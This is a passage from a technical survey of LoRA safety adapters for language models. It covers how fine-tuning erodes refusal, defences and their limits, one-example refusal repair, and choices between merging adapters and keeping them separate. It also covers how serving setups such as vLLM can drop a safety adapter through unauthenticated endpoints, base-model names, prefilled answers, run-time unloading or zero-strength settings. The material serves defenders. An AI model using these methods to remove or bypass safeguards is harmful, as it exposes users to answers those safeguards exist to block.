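Other researchers have found smaller effects. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on three ordinary tasks and tested it on 330 harmful prompts. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on grade-school mathematics, to 18.5% after database queries and to 30.9% after summarising conversations. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 23.6% to between 29.4% and 45.2%.

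Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller effect when they compared four types of adapter in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on about 20,800 conversations each and analysed 235 of the resulting models. The share of safe responses fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was within chance variation.

The average combines very different results. LoRA and IA³, which rescales some of the model's internal signals, were generally safer than two methods that train artificial tokens to place before the prompt. Results for one of these, P-Tuning, varied more than three times as much as those for IA³. Gemma became significantly less safe on average. Mistral, which gave safe responses only 55% of the time before fine-tuning, often became safer with LoRA or IA³. Taraghi and colleagues excluded 19 models whose conversational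 ability had collapsed, so their results cover only fine-tuning that went reasonably well.

Dataset size can't explain why 20,800 conversations did less damage than ten instructions. The amount of training also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, not just the number of examples. The conversations came largely from other chat models, so they may have changed the models' habits less than Alpaca did. Different judges also scored the results. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from a dataset's size or harmlessness.

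Lee and colleagues propose a score, computed before fine-tuning, that is meant to be higher when refusal is more fragile. It measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along one direction in each layer, giving more weight to later layers and less to layers where that direction lines up with the known refusal direction. Among the five models that were safe at the start, Gemma had the lowest score and was the only one below full compliance after 200 examples. A random ranking would have had a one-in-five chance of putting Gemma lowest. Gemma had also reached full compliance after ten examples, so its low score would have been falsely reassuring.

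### Training a safety adapter on new tasks

The original developers trained all of these models to refuse. The LoRI paper reports a rare test of safety behaviour learned by an adapter. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 3 8B on safety data, then trained copies of each adapter further on language understanding, mathematics or code.

Ordinary LoRA adapters lost much of their safety behaviour. The loss was greatest after training on language understanding, probably because that dataset was large (about 170,000 examples). LoRI adapters kept more of their safety behaviour, and the sparse version kept the most. Even after task training, it refused harmful requests more often than the dense version did after safety training alone.

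Sparsity helps because safety training and task training mostly change different entries in B. LoRI selects the most useful 10% of entries separately for safety and for each task. The measured overlap between two selections was about 1% of all entries, the same as would be expected from random selection. Task training therefore leaves roughly 90% of the safety entries unchanged.

The trade-off is that the sparse adapters generally did worse on the new tasks than the dense ones. The test also covers only accidental forgetting, because the task data was harmless and the training code changed only the chosen entries. Someone who wanted to remove the safety behaviour could change any entry.

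### Constraining or correcting the task update

Other methods protect refusal by limiting what a task adapter can change. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, works after training. It compares the weights of a safety-trained model with those of a version without safety training:

V = W_safe − W_unsafe

It then projects the task update onto the output directions of V in layers where the update departs too far from them. The method needs no safety examples, but it assumes that these directions can represent the new task as well as safety.

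That assumption is reasonable for a chat model, because its safety-trained and original versions differ in many ways. It is a poor assumption for a safety adapter, because V is then the adapter's update, (α/r)BA, which has only r output directions. With a rank-1 safety adapter, the projected task update could change each matrix's output along only one direction. This would explain why Ham and colleagues lost almost all of a customer's update when they projected it onto their own safety adapter's directions.

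SaLoRA (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and keeps the task adapter away from the directions that safety uses. In outline, the adapted matrix is

W' = W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

where the columns of U are the main output directions for harmful prompts. The task adapter can't write along those directions, however long it trains. It suits a low-rank safety adapter better, since blocking a few directions leaves thousands for the task. But U has to include every direction that matters, and the model may use others when it meets an unfamiliar jailbreak. Changes in later layers can also undo a refusal signal that an earlier layer has preserved.

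CSULoRA's corrections to the task adapter also depend on a good estimate of where safety lies. All three methods also need a cooperative operator. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning assume that a provider controls the process. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has that control, but one that publishes its weights cannot make others use these methods.

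### Small weight changes can do large damage

A provider might try to limit the damage by keeping the fine-tuned weights close to the originals. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on harmful examples while restricting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the original weights barely changed, going from 0.90 to 0.88. Unrestricted training on harmless task data moved the weights by more than 2.

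The distance between a model's weights and the original's is a poor guide to whether safety survives, because it doesn't measure the direction of the change. A model has billions of weights, so vast numbers of different settings are 0.9 away from the original, and training can move from one to another without increasing the distance. Lu and colleagues found the same problem with internal activations, whose distance from the original model's stayed nearly constant while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

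They also confined harmful training to rank-1 updates with randomly chosen input directions, and harmful behaviour returned in every trial. Blocking a few known directions can therefore leave many others through which training can remove refusal, and a task adapter isn't safe just because its rank is low.

Their own defence constrains the final internal state, from which the model chooses its next token. Before fine-tuning, the provider records this state for a few harmful prompts, called anchors. Training then minimises

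L_task + (λ/K) Σ ‖h(x_k) − h_ref(x_k)‖²

where x_k is one of K anchors, h is the current final state and h_ref is the recorded one. Lu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with customer data that was 10% harmful. Averaged over four tasks, the share of harmful answers was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, and task performance was the same. Even one anchor brought the share down to about 6%.

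When the researchers applied the constraint at layer 30 of 32, 55.9% of answers were still harmful, compared with 5.8% when they applied it at layer 32, because the last two layers could undo its effect. Methods that protect directions inside the network, such as SaLoRA, may have the same weakness.

A provider could use this method with a safety adapter by recording the anchor states with the adapter attached. But the method works by adding a term to the training loss, so it protects the model only if the provider runs the training. Lu and colleagues also note that it doesn't stop jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged.

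### Defences under longer and stronger attacks

Developers who publish weights need a defence they can build in before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen such defences. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it useless if someone trains it to be harmful. In each case, the designers assumed a limited attacker, for example by simulating a short attack during training.

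Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then continued the same harmful training for much longer than a typical test. They used three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how useful the model's answers would be for the harmful request.

Every defended model was more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at the start, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. A test that stopped early could have made some of these defences look effective.

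A defence called VAA did hold on Zephyr 7B, keeping its score at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable before the attack. It scored 0.425 on a set of general tests, compared with 0.664 for the original. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as capability fell, so the attacker would have ended up with a worse model. Each run used one random seed and all used the same harmful data, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

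TamperBench varies both the type of attack and its length. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with built-in defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Two of the attacks used harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and the other with an adapter. Six used harmful data, and one altered the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful model whose general knowledge score fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search could have picked broken models. Qwen3 8B's score, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% when they maximised harmfulness alone.

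On every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Harmful training with an adapter averaged 0.81, almost the same as the 0.82 for full fine-tuning. The most effective attack overall, which trains the model on jailbreak-style prompts, averaged 0.84. More limited tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar scores, so larger models were no more resistant.

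Harmless training was much less damaging. On the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct, its average score was 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. The 0.35 overstates the damage an ordinary developer should expect, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that did the most harm.

The built-in defences helped little. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model's knowledge score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some defences did better against a weak attack. When the researchers tuned Booster against short training on data that was 2% harmful, the score for Qwen3 8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength adapter attack, no version of the defences they tuned brought the score below 0.82. A provider could therefore use such a defence to reduce accidental damage, but shouldn't expect it to stop a determined attacker.

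### Repairing refusal with one example

Refusal that is easy to remove may also be easy to restore. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues repaired damaged models by training them on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Repaired | After summarisation training | Repaired |
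|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

Every repaired model was at least as safe as the original, and summarisation scores fell by at most 0.3 points. On Llama 2 7B, the repair took a minute or two of extra GPU time. It also worked when the harmful training data included the repair question paired with a harmful answer.

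How far the attack success rate fell depended on the example used. On a version of Llama 2 7B with a rate of 95.2%, refusals of a general request about bypassing security lowered it to between 0.0% and 0.3%. A refusal about malware lowered it to 16.4%, and one about financial advice to 15.2%. Adding more examples improved safety only slightly and reduced task performance.

One example can be enough to restore refusal because training on different refusals changes the weights in much the same way. The researchers split the gradient from a single refusal into independent directions for each weight matrix. The 20 strongest directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model, and overlapped heavily with those from the full set of refusals. This fits the other evidence that plain refusal needs few directions, and suggests that harmful training had suppressed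 refusal without erasing what it depends on.

This repair is useful to an honest operator. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could run it after every job and then repeat the safety tests. It should check especially for over-refusal, which repeated training on one refusal might increase.

Someone who controls the weights can skip the repair or undo it with further training, and can also leave out a separate safety adapter. The repair therefore protects a hosted service much better than a published model.

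### Comparing adapters with full fine-tuning

A developer choosing how to install safety needs to know whether refusals from an adapter survive later training as well as refusals from full fine-tuning. None of the studies described here installs safety both ways and then applies the same further training to both. The LoRI paper comes closest, reporting a refusal rate of 94.8% after full fine-tuning on the safety data and 91.6% with an ordinary rank-32 adapter, but the researchers continued training only the adapters. TamperBench compares adapters with full fine-tuning only as ways of removing safety.

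Safety behaviour trained with an adapter could survive further fine-tuning better or worse than behaviour trained with full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning spread its changes over dozens of directions, so some might stay intact when later training disturbs others. An adapter's smaller set of changes might be easier to cancel, but it might also overlap less with the weights that a new task needs to change.

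A matched experiment could settle this as follows:

1. Start with a base model that answers many harmful requests. Install refusal with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 1, 16 and 128, using the same safety data and a separately tuned learning rate for each.
2. Choose checkpoints with equal attack success and over-refusal rates. Otherwise, one method might seem more durable only because it started out safer.
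3. Merge the adapters, so that every version is an ordinary model with the same set of weights.
4. Train each version further on the same data in the same order. Use several harmless tasks, and include one dataset with a small share of harmful examples. Run this once with a new task adapter and once with full fine-tuning.
5. Give the base model without safety training the same further training, as a control.
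6. Measure attack success, over-refusal and task performance at several points, including well after task performance has levelled off.

Merging the safety adapter into the base model in the third step wouldn't bias the runs that train a new task adapter. The total weights are the same whether the safety adapter is merged or kept separate and frozen, so the new adapter gets the same gradients, apart from rounding. Continuing to train the safety adapter itself, as in the LoRI test, would need a separate run.

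The result could be the share of the original safety benefit that remains after t steps:

R(t) = [a_base(t) − a_safe(t)] / [a_base(0) − a_safe(0)]

a_safe is the attack success rate of the model with safety training, and a_base is the rate for the control, the base model without it. Suppose the rates start at 5% and 40%, a difference of 35 points. If they are 24% and 45% after task training, the difference is 21 points, and the model has kept 60% of the benefit of safety training. The control matters because task training can also make the base model more or less likely to answer.

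About 1,100 harmful prompts per model would give an 80% chance of telling a 20% attack success rate from a 25% one. Differences between training runs could be a bigger problem, given that Gemma's three runs in *Skin-Deep* ranged from 48% to 80%. The experiment should therefore repeat both the safety training and the later training with at least five random seeds.

Before release, a developer can test a single adapter by fine-tuning the adapted model on two or three harmless tasks that customers are likely to use, at a few learning rates, and repeating the safety tests at several checkpoints. If the model refuses far fewer harmful requests, the developer can restrict customer fine-tuning or repair each model after customers fine-tune it. If customers will receive the weights, the test estimates only accidental damage, and the developer should assume that someone can deliberately remove the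 refusals.

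## Deciding whether to merge the adapter or keep it separate

Once a safety adapter has passed its tests, the developer has to choose between shipping it as a separate file and merging it into the base model. Both versions give the same answers apart from rounding differences, so the developer can't use safety tests to choose between them. The choice affects how easily someone can remove the safety behaviour and how quickly the developer can correct it.

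### Who can remove the safety behaviour

The answer depends mainly on which files a person holds or controls.

| Person | Leave the adapter out? | Replace it? | Train the safety away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with only API access | No | No | No, unless the service offers fine-tuning |
| Customer who can choose adapters | Yes, if choosing another adapter unloads it | Yes, if the service allows it | Yes, if the customer can train or upload adapters |
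| Holder of the base model and a separate adapter | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes, but has no need to |
| Holder of merged weights | Only by obtaining the base model | Only by obtaining the base model | Yes |

A user with only API access cannot reach the weights but can still jailbreak the model, and jailbreaks work equally well whether the adapter is merged or separate. The choice matters for this user only when the operator makes a mistake, such as starting a server without the adapter file.

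If the service loads one adapter at a time, a customer who chooses a coding adapter unloads the safety adapter, possibly by accident. Merging the safety adapter into the base model prevents that, but the coding adapter can still weaken refusal, because the combined weights are W + Δ_s + Δ_t whether the safety adapter is merged or loaded alongside the coding adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* describes this third-party risk.

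Someone who has the base model and a separate adapter can choose not to load the adapter. Training the adapter never changed the base weights W, so leaving it out restores the base model exactly, with no data or further training. This is equally easy at any rank, even if the adapter resists every known jailbreak.

Merging stops users from simply switching the adapter off, but it gives no lasting protection. If the base model is public, anyone can download it and ignore the merged version. If the developer has also published the adapter file, anyone can subtract it from the merged weights. Without either, someone who has the merged weights can still train refusal away, often with little data. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen found in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) that someone with several merged low-rank fine-tunes of the same base model can sometimes recover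 its original weights.

### What a separate adapter makes easier

A separate adapter is quicker to update because its file is far smaller than a merged model. Rollback is also simple, since the operator only has to load the previous adapter. Subtracting a merged update from the weights can leave small rounding errors, so a developer who merges should also keep the original base weights.

Keeping the adapter separate also helps with audits. An auditor can run the same prompts with the adapter on and off to measure its contribution, and can confirm that the base model hasn't changed. Operators can also record whether the adapter ran, which can differ from what they intended.

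Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, found such a difference while testing ways to restrict a capability. They trained an adapter to improve a model's use of software tools, then added a gate that was supposed to switch it off for unauthorised requests. Monitors attached directly to the adapter recorded 1,225 calls on requests where it should have been off, compared with about 2.9 million where it was allowed. The unauthorised calls were a tiny share, but the gate's setting would not have revealed them. An auditor checking a safety adapter would instead look for requests on which it should have run but didn't.

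The drawback of keeping the adapter separate is that it depends on one exact base model. Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit* let app developers train adapters for the language model built into Apple's operating systems, but each adapter worked with only one version of that model. Developers had to retrain their adapters whenever Apple changed the model, and Apple has ended support for adapters as of OS 27. Merging prevents this mismatch, although the developer still has to repeat the safety training for each new base model.

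### Weighing configuration errors against slower fixes

A merged model is simpler to run because it loads as one file, needs no extra computation, and has no setting that can switch safety off by mistake. However, every correction requires the developer to build, test and distribute a whole new model.

A rough calculation can help with this trade-off. Suppose a share f of harmful requests reaches the model without the adapter. If a₀ is the base model's attack success rate and a_s is the adapted model's, the average rate rises by

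f(a₀ − a_s)

For Mou and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B adapter, a₀ is 18.30% and a_s is 0.45%, so losing the adapter on 1% of requests would raise the overall rate by about 0.18 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer finds a new weakness every 90 days, each weakness adds 5 points to the attack success rate, and a merged model takes three days longer to fix. The delay raises the average attack success rate by (3/90) × 5, or about 0.17 points. With these invented figures, the two choices are about equally safe. A developer with reliable servers and frequent updates should prefer a separate adapter, and one with many independent operators should prefer merging. Both estimates are probably too low, because attackers would send more requests once they noticed either weakness.

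A developer can also combine the two approaches by merging the main safety adapter at each scheduled release and attaching small patches in between. If a patch fails to load, users still have the protection in the merged weights. The developer would have to test the merged model both with and without the patch.

### Different refusals for different users

With separate adapters, a provider can apply several policies to one base model. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) presents such a system for chat services that charge for individual features, such as mathematics or writing database queries. The system has one refusal adapter for each feature. When a client logs in, the server checks which features the client may use, combines the refusal adapters for all the others, and attaches the result to the base model.

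To make each adapter resist jailbreaks, the training procedure searched for small changes to the model's internal activations that would make it answer a locked question, then trained the adapter to refuse despite those changes. It also kept answers to general questions close to the base model's.

Adding several of these adapters together made the model refuse almost everything, because their pushes towards refusal reinforced one another. The server therefore limits the size of the combined update in each layer to

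c = τ max_i ‖Δ_i‖₂

where ‖Δ_i‖₂ is the largest singular value of adapter i's update and τ is a constant no greater than 1. If the combined update has a larger singular value than c, the server scales the whole update down. On a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, τ = 0.8 kept refusal complete for three locked features without reducing performance on the fourth.

In the main tests, on three models and four features, the adapters blocked the locked features completely, and scores on the unlocked ones fell by at most 7 points. The strongest jailbreak method succeeded 3% to 5% of the time against the adapters, compared with 68% to 97% against models trained to unlock a feature when the prompt contained a password. The test looked for refusal words such as "sorry", so it would have missed an answer that apologised and then helped.

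Attaching an adapter took about one second and detaching it took 0.02 seconds. The server has to do this only once per session. Without adapters, the provider could need a separate fine-tuned model for every combination of locked features, or 15 models for four features.

The features weren't fully separable. Locking general knowledge on Llama 3 8B lowered its mathematics score from 28% to 22%, because the general-knowledge test contains mathematics questions. A safety policy could have the same problem. For example, an adapter that blocks questions about chemical weapons might also block questions about ordinary chemistry.

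LOCKET's protection depends on clients having only API access. As He and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work has shown that someone with the weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning. Someone with the base model and separate adapters would not even need to fine-tune.

### Putting the dangerous capability in the removable part

A refusal adapter leaves the model's dangerous knowledge in place, so losing the adapter makes the model less safe. A developer could instead put that knowledge in a removable module and leave the module out for most users. Losing that module would make the model less capable.

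In Huang and Singh's main system, missing or malformed authorisation turns the restricted module off, which is the safe outcome. The same rule applied to a safety adapter would remove protection whenever the authorisation data was faulty. An attacker can also remove a safety adapter without any training, whereas restoring a missing capability requires either a copy of the module or enough data to teach the capability again.

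The capability has to be absent from the rest of the model for this to work, and ordinary training spreads it throughout the weights. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, address this with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every MLP layer before pretraining starts. The layer's output is

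h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

where E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on, and each other E_i is a module that m_i switches on or off.

When the training text is about virology, both the main network and the virology module help predict it. Each training step updates the module but only sometimes updates the main network (half the time in the experiments on real data), so virology knowledge collects mostly in the module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the main network works well with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology.

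Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories with a model of 26 million weights. They compared it with five other methods, including the three in the table below. Data filtering trains a separate model on data that excludes the restricted topic. The adapter method trains a base model on filtered data and then adds a low-rank adapter for each topic. MaxEnt trains a model on everything and then applies a step that is meant to remove its knowledge of the restricted topic.

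In the table, a model that scores 1 matches a baseline trained on all the data, and one that scores 0.77 matches that baseline 77% of the way through its training. For the last column, the researchers retrained each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
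| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while the MaxEnt model recovered almost completely. The adapters have the lowest scores in the last two columns, but their base model was also worse at general stories. Even the filtered models score well on removed topics because knowledge of ordinary English helps with any story.

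The pattern was similar in a model with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The retraining used 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the original training text on that subject. This simulates an attacker with limited resources. Roland and colleagues expect that much more data or computing power would partly restore the capability, even in a filtered model.

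Low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test. In a smaller experiment, building GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters also made little difference. An adapter can therefore hold a removable capability, provided the base model hasn't already learned it. Two other tests favoured GRAM. Switching on several GRAM modules at once left virology performance unchanged, while combining several adapters reduced performance on every subject. When half the training data had no subject labels, the score after removal was 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

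The gap between kept and removed capabilities, relative to a baseline of the same size, widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. All the tests measured text prediction, so they don't show directly how much help a model could give with a dangerous task. The effect of later instruction training is also unknown. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model, and some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

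GRAM also has to start before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who is adapting an existing model. A model built this way would still need refusal training for harmful requests that draw on general abilities. Writing a threatening letter, for example, takes only ordinary language skills, which no developer would remove.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to behaviour and to open-weight models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training two adapters together with reinforcement learning. When a detector flags unintended behaviour, the training step updates only the adapter that the developer plans to discard, so removing that adapter should make the model safer.

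*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put public and private capabilities in the same released weights. Rearranging about 5% of the weights with a secret key unlocks the private capabilities. In one test, a model could recall 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. An attacker who retrained the public version on half the biographies recovered none of the others. The experiments covered only models with 180 million and 650 million weights, and they don't rule out stronger attacks. The private capability is still in the file, so a leaked key would expose it in every copy, a risk that deleting a module before release avoids.

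### Choosing for each kind of deployment

On devices, the app developer and sometimes the owner can affect what runs. Microsoft lets developers load their own adapters onto Phi Silica, the language model built into Windows. If the safety behaviour were in a separate adapter, loading the app's adapter might displace it. Merging the safety behaviour into the device's model avoids this, but the app's adapter could still weaken refusal. Windows also filters prompts and responses outside the model, though developers can adjust how sensitive the filters are. Apple limited the risk by requiring developers to request permission before deploying adapters in their apps.

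Anyone who downloads an open-weight release can choose which files to load. Anthropic noted in a July 2026 statement that developers can't withdraw weights after release and that guardrails are very difficult to apply to them. Merging is still worthwhile because most people will run the model as they receive it. A developer worried about deliberate misuse should decide which capabilities to release, since a safety adapter, merged or separate, won't stop someone determined to remove it.

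| Deployment | Recommended choice | Main reason | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with one policy | Merge at each release and attach urgent fixes | A loading error can't remove the main protection | Jailbreaks, and fixes that fail to load |
| Hosted model with several policies or customer adapters | Merge the protections everyone needs and attach the rest | One base model can serve every policy | Customer adapters may weaken refusal |
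| Device | Merge, and filter prompts and answers outside the model | An app's adapter can't displace the safety adapter | Slow updates, and owners who can alter the files |
| Open-weight release | Merge, and remove dangerous capability modules first if the model has them | Ordinary users get the safe version by default | Anyone can train refusal away or try to teach the missing capability |

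## Securing a service that depends on a safety adapter

An attached safety adapter protects users only if the server applies it at the right strength to every request. Several ordinary faults can prevent this without causing an error, and the model will go on writing fluent answers.

Suppose a company runs a chat service and a coding assistant on one server, using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. The server holds a safety adapter, a coding adapter and a base model that answers many harmful requests. When a customer asks the coding assistant for a script, the safety adapter could be dropped at any point between the customer's login and the model's answer.

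### From login to adapter selection

Each request should first go through a gateway, a program that identifies the customer and decides what they may use. If a request can reach the model server by another route, nothing guarantees that the server will use the safety adapter. An operator can require clients to send vLLM a secret key, but vLLM's *Security* documentation page lists several endpoints (addresses where the server accepts requests) that work without one. One of these, included for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker, offers the same text generation as the protected endpoints. To block such routes, the page recommends a reverse proxy, which receives all outside traffic and forwards only requests for approved endpoints. Comparing the server's log with the gateway's would reveal a request that bypassed the gateway, because it would appear only in the server's log.

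The request also names a model. In vLLM, a client selects an adapter by putting its name in the field that would otherwise name the base model, which stays callable by its own name. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* gives the example of a server running Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with one adapter for database queries. The server lists both as available models and can process requests for both in parallel. A customer who entered the base model's name would get a normal-looking answer without the adapter's protection. The gateway should therefore ignore the name the customer sent and set one based on their account. Merging the safety adapter into the base model also prevents this problem, because the base model's name then refers to a protected model.

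A misspelt adapter name can also let a request bypass the safety adapter. Dynamo, a serving system from NVIDIA, requires the name in the request to match the adapter's exactly, including capital letters. A mismatch that only returns an error is harmless, but some gateways may retry failed requests with a default model. If that default is the unprotected base model, the retried request runs without the safety adapter.

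The server then selects the adapter. vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so the company has to merge the safety adapter into the base model or concatenate it with the coding adapter beforehand.

vLLM lets an operator register a default adapter for each type of input, such as sound or images, and applies it automatically. But if a prompt contains two types with different defaults, vLLM applies neither, so the model can run without its safety adapter. Tests with sound alone and images alone would both pass, so the operator also needs to test prompts that combine them.

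### From loading to the answer

Loading can go wrong because the server has the wrong file. vLLM can replace an adapter with a new version under the same name, so the name doesn't identify a fixed set of weights. The operator should log the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

Some services use separate machines to process the prompt and generate the answer. NVIDIA tells operators who run vLLM this way to load the adapter on both kinds of machine. Operators who test only one kind could fail to notice that the adapter is missing from the other.

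An adapter file can also load in the wrong format. Adapter files for mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP block into many smaller networks, come in two layouts. When one server holds both, vLLM relies on the operator to declare each file's layout. If the operator declares the wrong one, the file loads without an error, but the model produces garbage, so a single test prompt should reveal the mistake.

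Mistakes in scaling are harder to notice. Some adapters use a multiplier of α/√r instead of α/r. With α = 32 and r = 16, α/√r gives 8 and α/r gives 2, so an adapter trained with α/√r but served with α/r would run at a quarter of its intended strength. Because refusal can collapse suddenly below a certain strength, this mismatch could remove most of the protection even though the adapter still slightly changes the model's answers.

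The operator can also accidentally disable part of an adapter. vLLM has a setting that restricts adapters to chosen matrices, which can improve speed. If the operator restricted them to the attention output projection, a safety adapter trained only on the up projections would load but do nothing. The operator could find the restriction in the server's configuration and see its effect by running test prompts.

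A client can bypass even a correctly applied adapter by writing the beginning of the model's answer. vLLM's plain completion endpoint allows this because it continues whatever text the client sends, and even fail-closed training did not reliably stop the attack. The gateway should block that endpoint for ordinary users and reject chat requests that include a partly written answer.

### Changing adapters while the server runs

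vLLM can load and unload adapters without restarting. This feature is off by default, and an operator has to turn it on with a separate setting. The vLLM security documentation warns that it "is not a secure operation" and advises against enabling it where untrusted clients can reach the server. An operator who needs it should use a proxy or network controls to restrict the loading and unloading endpoints to trusted administrators.

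Requiring an API key isn't enough, because the key that lets a client use the chat endpoint also lets it load and unload adapters. A customer with direct access to the server could unload the safety adapter or replace it with another under the same name. Another endpoint, which doesn't require a key, can change the model's weights. vLLM therefore recommends allowing only the endpoints that users need instead of trying to list the dangerous ones.

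An optional plugin can also load adapters automatically. When a request names an unfamiliar adapter, the plugin searches a local folder or Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and loads a match. vLLM's documentation describes remote downloads as insecure and unsuitable for production. Searching a local folder is safer only if untrusted people can't write to it.

Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI models, recommends loading approved adapters at start-up and blocking any deployment that enables changes at run time. It points out that someone could load an adapter, use it and unload it without changing a file on disk. Red Hat also suggests an alert for unexpected changes to the server's list of models. That would catch an added or removed adapter but could miss one replaced under the same name, so the operator also needs to check the hash of the adapter in use.

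### Attestation and the zero-strength adapter

A customer usually has to take the operator's word for which model and adapter are running. Attestation provides evidence from the computer's processor instead. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service that uses it. Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) runs a virtual machine in memory that the cloud company can't read. Before sending a prompt, the customer checks the service as follows:

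1. The customer's software opens an encrypted connection and sends a fresh random number.
2. The service returns a quote, a statement signed by the hardware that contains hashes of the software the machine started with. The quote also includes a hash computed from the random number, the start-up log and the connection's public key.
3. The customer's software checks that the signature is valid, that the processor's security updates are current, and that the machine started with approved software.
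4. It also checks that the quote matches the random number and the connection. The random number prevents someone from reusing an old quote, and the public key prevents an impostor from passing on a quote from a genuine machine.
5. If every check passes, the customer sends the prompt.

The adapter's owner makes the same checks before releasing the key that decrypts the adapter.

The attestation quote shows which loading program the machine started with, and that program has to make sure the right adapter reaches the model. If it checks the adapter file's hash and then opens the file again, someone could swap the file between the two steps. Li and colleagues avoid this by checking the bytes in memory and passing those same bytes to the model.

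In their tests, the service passed 144 attestation sessions over 12 restarts. When an automatic update changed three entries in the start-up menu, the machine failed the checks before the owner had released the key. The loader also rejected adapter packages with the wrong identifier, hash, key or size.

An adapter can pass all of these checks and still have no effect if its strength is set to 0. Li and colleagues confirmed this on models with 4 and 8 billion weights, using two test prompts. The adapter changed the output at its normal strength, but at a strength of 0 the output matched that of the model with the adapter disabled, token for token. The adapter would also have no effect if the software loaded its matrices but never connected them to the model. An operator therefore has to check the strength setting and the model's behaviour as well as the file.

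Attestation also can't show that an approved adapter works well. If the developer approves one that fails against jailbreaks, the service will still run it. The adapters in this study tracked conversation details and wrote summaries, but the same checks would work for a safety adapter.

Speed is the main practical obstacle, because the whole model ran on an ordinary processor. The protections themselves added only about a quarter of a second per request. In a matched test of the 8-billion-weight model, generating an answer took an average of 15.1 seconds on that processor and 0.41 seconds on an Nvidia H20, a chip designed for AI. The H20 had its own attestation but was not part of the two-party system, so the operator of a fast chat service would have to extend the checks to cover such a chip.

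### Adapters from other people

A service may also load adapters that its operator did not train. *Audit Before You Merge* checked 80 public adapters found by searching for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. Only six both named the correct base model and had an update large enough to have any effect. Of the 62 that would load, 41 were for a different base model. Many of these probably work on their own base models, so the result shows how often someone choosing from search results would get an unsuitable file, not how many adapters are faulty.

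One adapter's public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Llama 3.1 still produced sensible text with the adapter applied, and a test on ten short prompts missed the mismatch. The adapted model chose the same next token as the base model 80% of the time, similar to the 60% to 80% for four properly matched adapters. But adding the mismatched adapter to a merge of those four lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 61.5% to 38.1%. The ten-prompt test did detect another adapter whose update was almost zero, because the model with that adapter always chose the same next token as the base model.

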